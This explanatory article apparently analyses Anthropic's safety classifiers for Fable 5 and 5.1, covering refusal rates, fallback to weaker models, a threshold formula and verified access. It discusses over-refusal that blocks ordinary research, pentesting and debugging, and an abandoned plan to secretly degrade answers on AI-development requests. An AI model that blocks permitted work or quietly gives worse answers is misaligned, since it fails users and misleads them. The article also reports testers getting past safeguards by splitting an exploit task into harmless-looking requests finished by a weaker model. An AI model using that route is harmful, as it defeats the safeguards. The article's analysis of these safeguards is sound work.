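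The system card reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in a test that used the settings of Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the figure covers only the model's own refusals. Fable 5 refused 0.59% on the same test, even though its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

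The outside tests also show a limit to what a margin can prevent. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, they got one by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic would have to block those harmless-looking requests to stop this with a wider margin.

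### The dispute over the wide margin

Anthropic mainly argues that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which justifies accepting even a large number of false positives. Its tests partly support this concern. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists, though six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

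Anthropic's second argument is that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. It told Fortune (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026) that it recognised some harmless requests might be blocked at first, but wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could.

Biologists were little worse off with the broad classifier than with a delayed launch, because they would have been unable to use Fable 5 for biology either way. They were worse off only compared with a launch that had a narrower classifier. The main disagreement is therefore whether a narrower classifier would have been safe enough in June, which nobody outside Anthropic can answer without miss rates for both versions.

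The classifiers could deprive researchers of substantial help. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein experts, but in August it acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Security professionals can't use Fable 5 for authorised penetration tests, and after July programmers were interrupted more often during ordinary debugging. Fortune reports that some users had already complained about Anthropic's filters blocking harmless requests.

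The wide margin is probably most useful against people who have to use the public product. Anthropic partly justifies the broad biology classifier by the danger from well-resourced groups, but it also says that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic doesn't think such attackers are currently prioritizing this, and it judges that the classifiers still reduce the risk significantly.

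The classifier for AI development drew the angriest reaction. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers to such requests worse without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and critics warned that it would prevent academics from testing the model properly. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback the next day. A hidden false positive is worse for users than a visible one because they don't know to rephrase the request or choose another model, and they may rely on a bad answer. It is also worse for the operator, which will get fewer reports of its mistakes.

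### How fallback changes the best threshold

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful. Let H be the harm if the strong model answers a harmful request, h the harm if the weaker one does, and c the cost to an honest user of getting the weaker model's answer. The system should fall back when

p(H − h) > (1 − p)c.

For a refusal, h is zero and c is how bad it is for the user to get no answer. Suppose a harmful answer from the strong model is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The system should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. If the weaker model's answer would do a tenth of the harm, and a wrong fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a wrong refusal, the system should fall back when the chance of harm is above about 0.011%.

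Fallback therefore justifies a threshold about one-ninth as high in this example. Each false positive does a tenth as much harm, but if the lower threshold produces ten times as many false positives, honest users as a group are no better off.

Users also differ greatly in how much they lose when Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. A student may lose almost nothing, since Opus 4.8 answered all 120 exam questions, but a scientist designing a protein loses the ability they chose Fable 5 for.

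The handling of a flagged request also depends on the product. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but its standard interface for developers blocks the request unless they turn on the fallback or write their own. In the informal test, Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer. The tester warns that one such error can stop a larger task shared by several AI agents.

The weaker model can differ by domain. In August, biology requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Fable 5.1 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52% of trials on a test with the Firefox browser, which may be why Anthropic didn't choose it for these requests.

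### Verified access

Verifying users gives the system information that the text of a request lacks. At launch, Anthropic planned a programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Like the higher self-harm threshold for verified pharmacists, the programme would loosen only the classifiers that interfere with the person's work.

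Giving verified researchers their own version also makes a strict threshold more reasonable for everyone else. Suppose the public system receives 1,000 requests about modifying viruses, ten of which are harmful, and flags them all. Only 1% of the flags are correct. If 900 of the harmless requests came from verified researchers who now use their own version, the public system flags the remaining 100, and 10% of the flags are correct with the same classifier and threshold.

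Some errors then move to the verification process, which may reject an honest researcher without a well-known employer, or accept someone who later misuses the model or loses a password. Enrolment also takes time. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports the first participants in a programme for life scientists it is setting up with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still have to use the weaker Opus models for this work. For cybersecurity, Anthropic offers verified users Opus 5 and plans to add Mythos 5.1.

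Export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so in June it suspended access for everyone.

### Whether Anthropic fitted the thresholds together

No public document seems to show that Anthropic fitted the thresholds of these classifiers together. Its posts describe the margin for each domain separately, and it released updates one domain at a time. Anthropic could still have used a shared budget or a common rule for trading false positives against misses, or different teams could have made the decisions independently.

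Anthropic presents the figure of less than 5% of sessions as a result of its tuning, not as a limit. If the system had already reached a fixed limit, another classifier would have had to flag fewer sessions to make room for the additional coding flags in July, and Anthropic doesn't mention any such reduction. Outsiders would need each classifier's flag rate, the overlap between classifiers, and the miss rates before and after each update to work out how flags and misses are distributed across domains.
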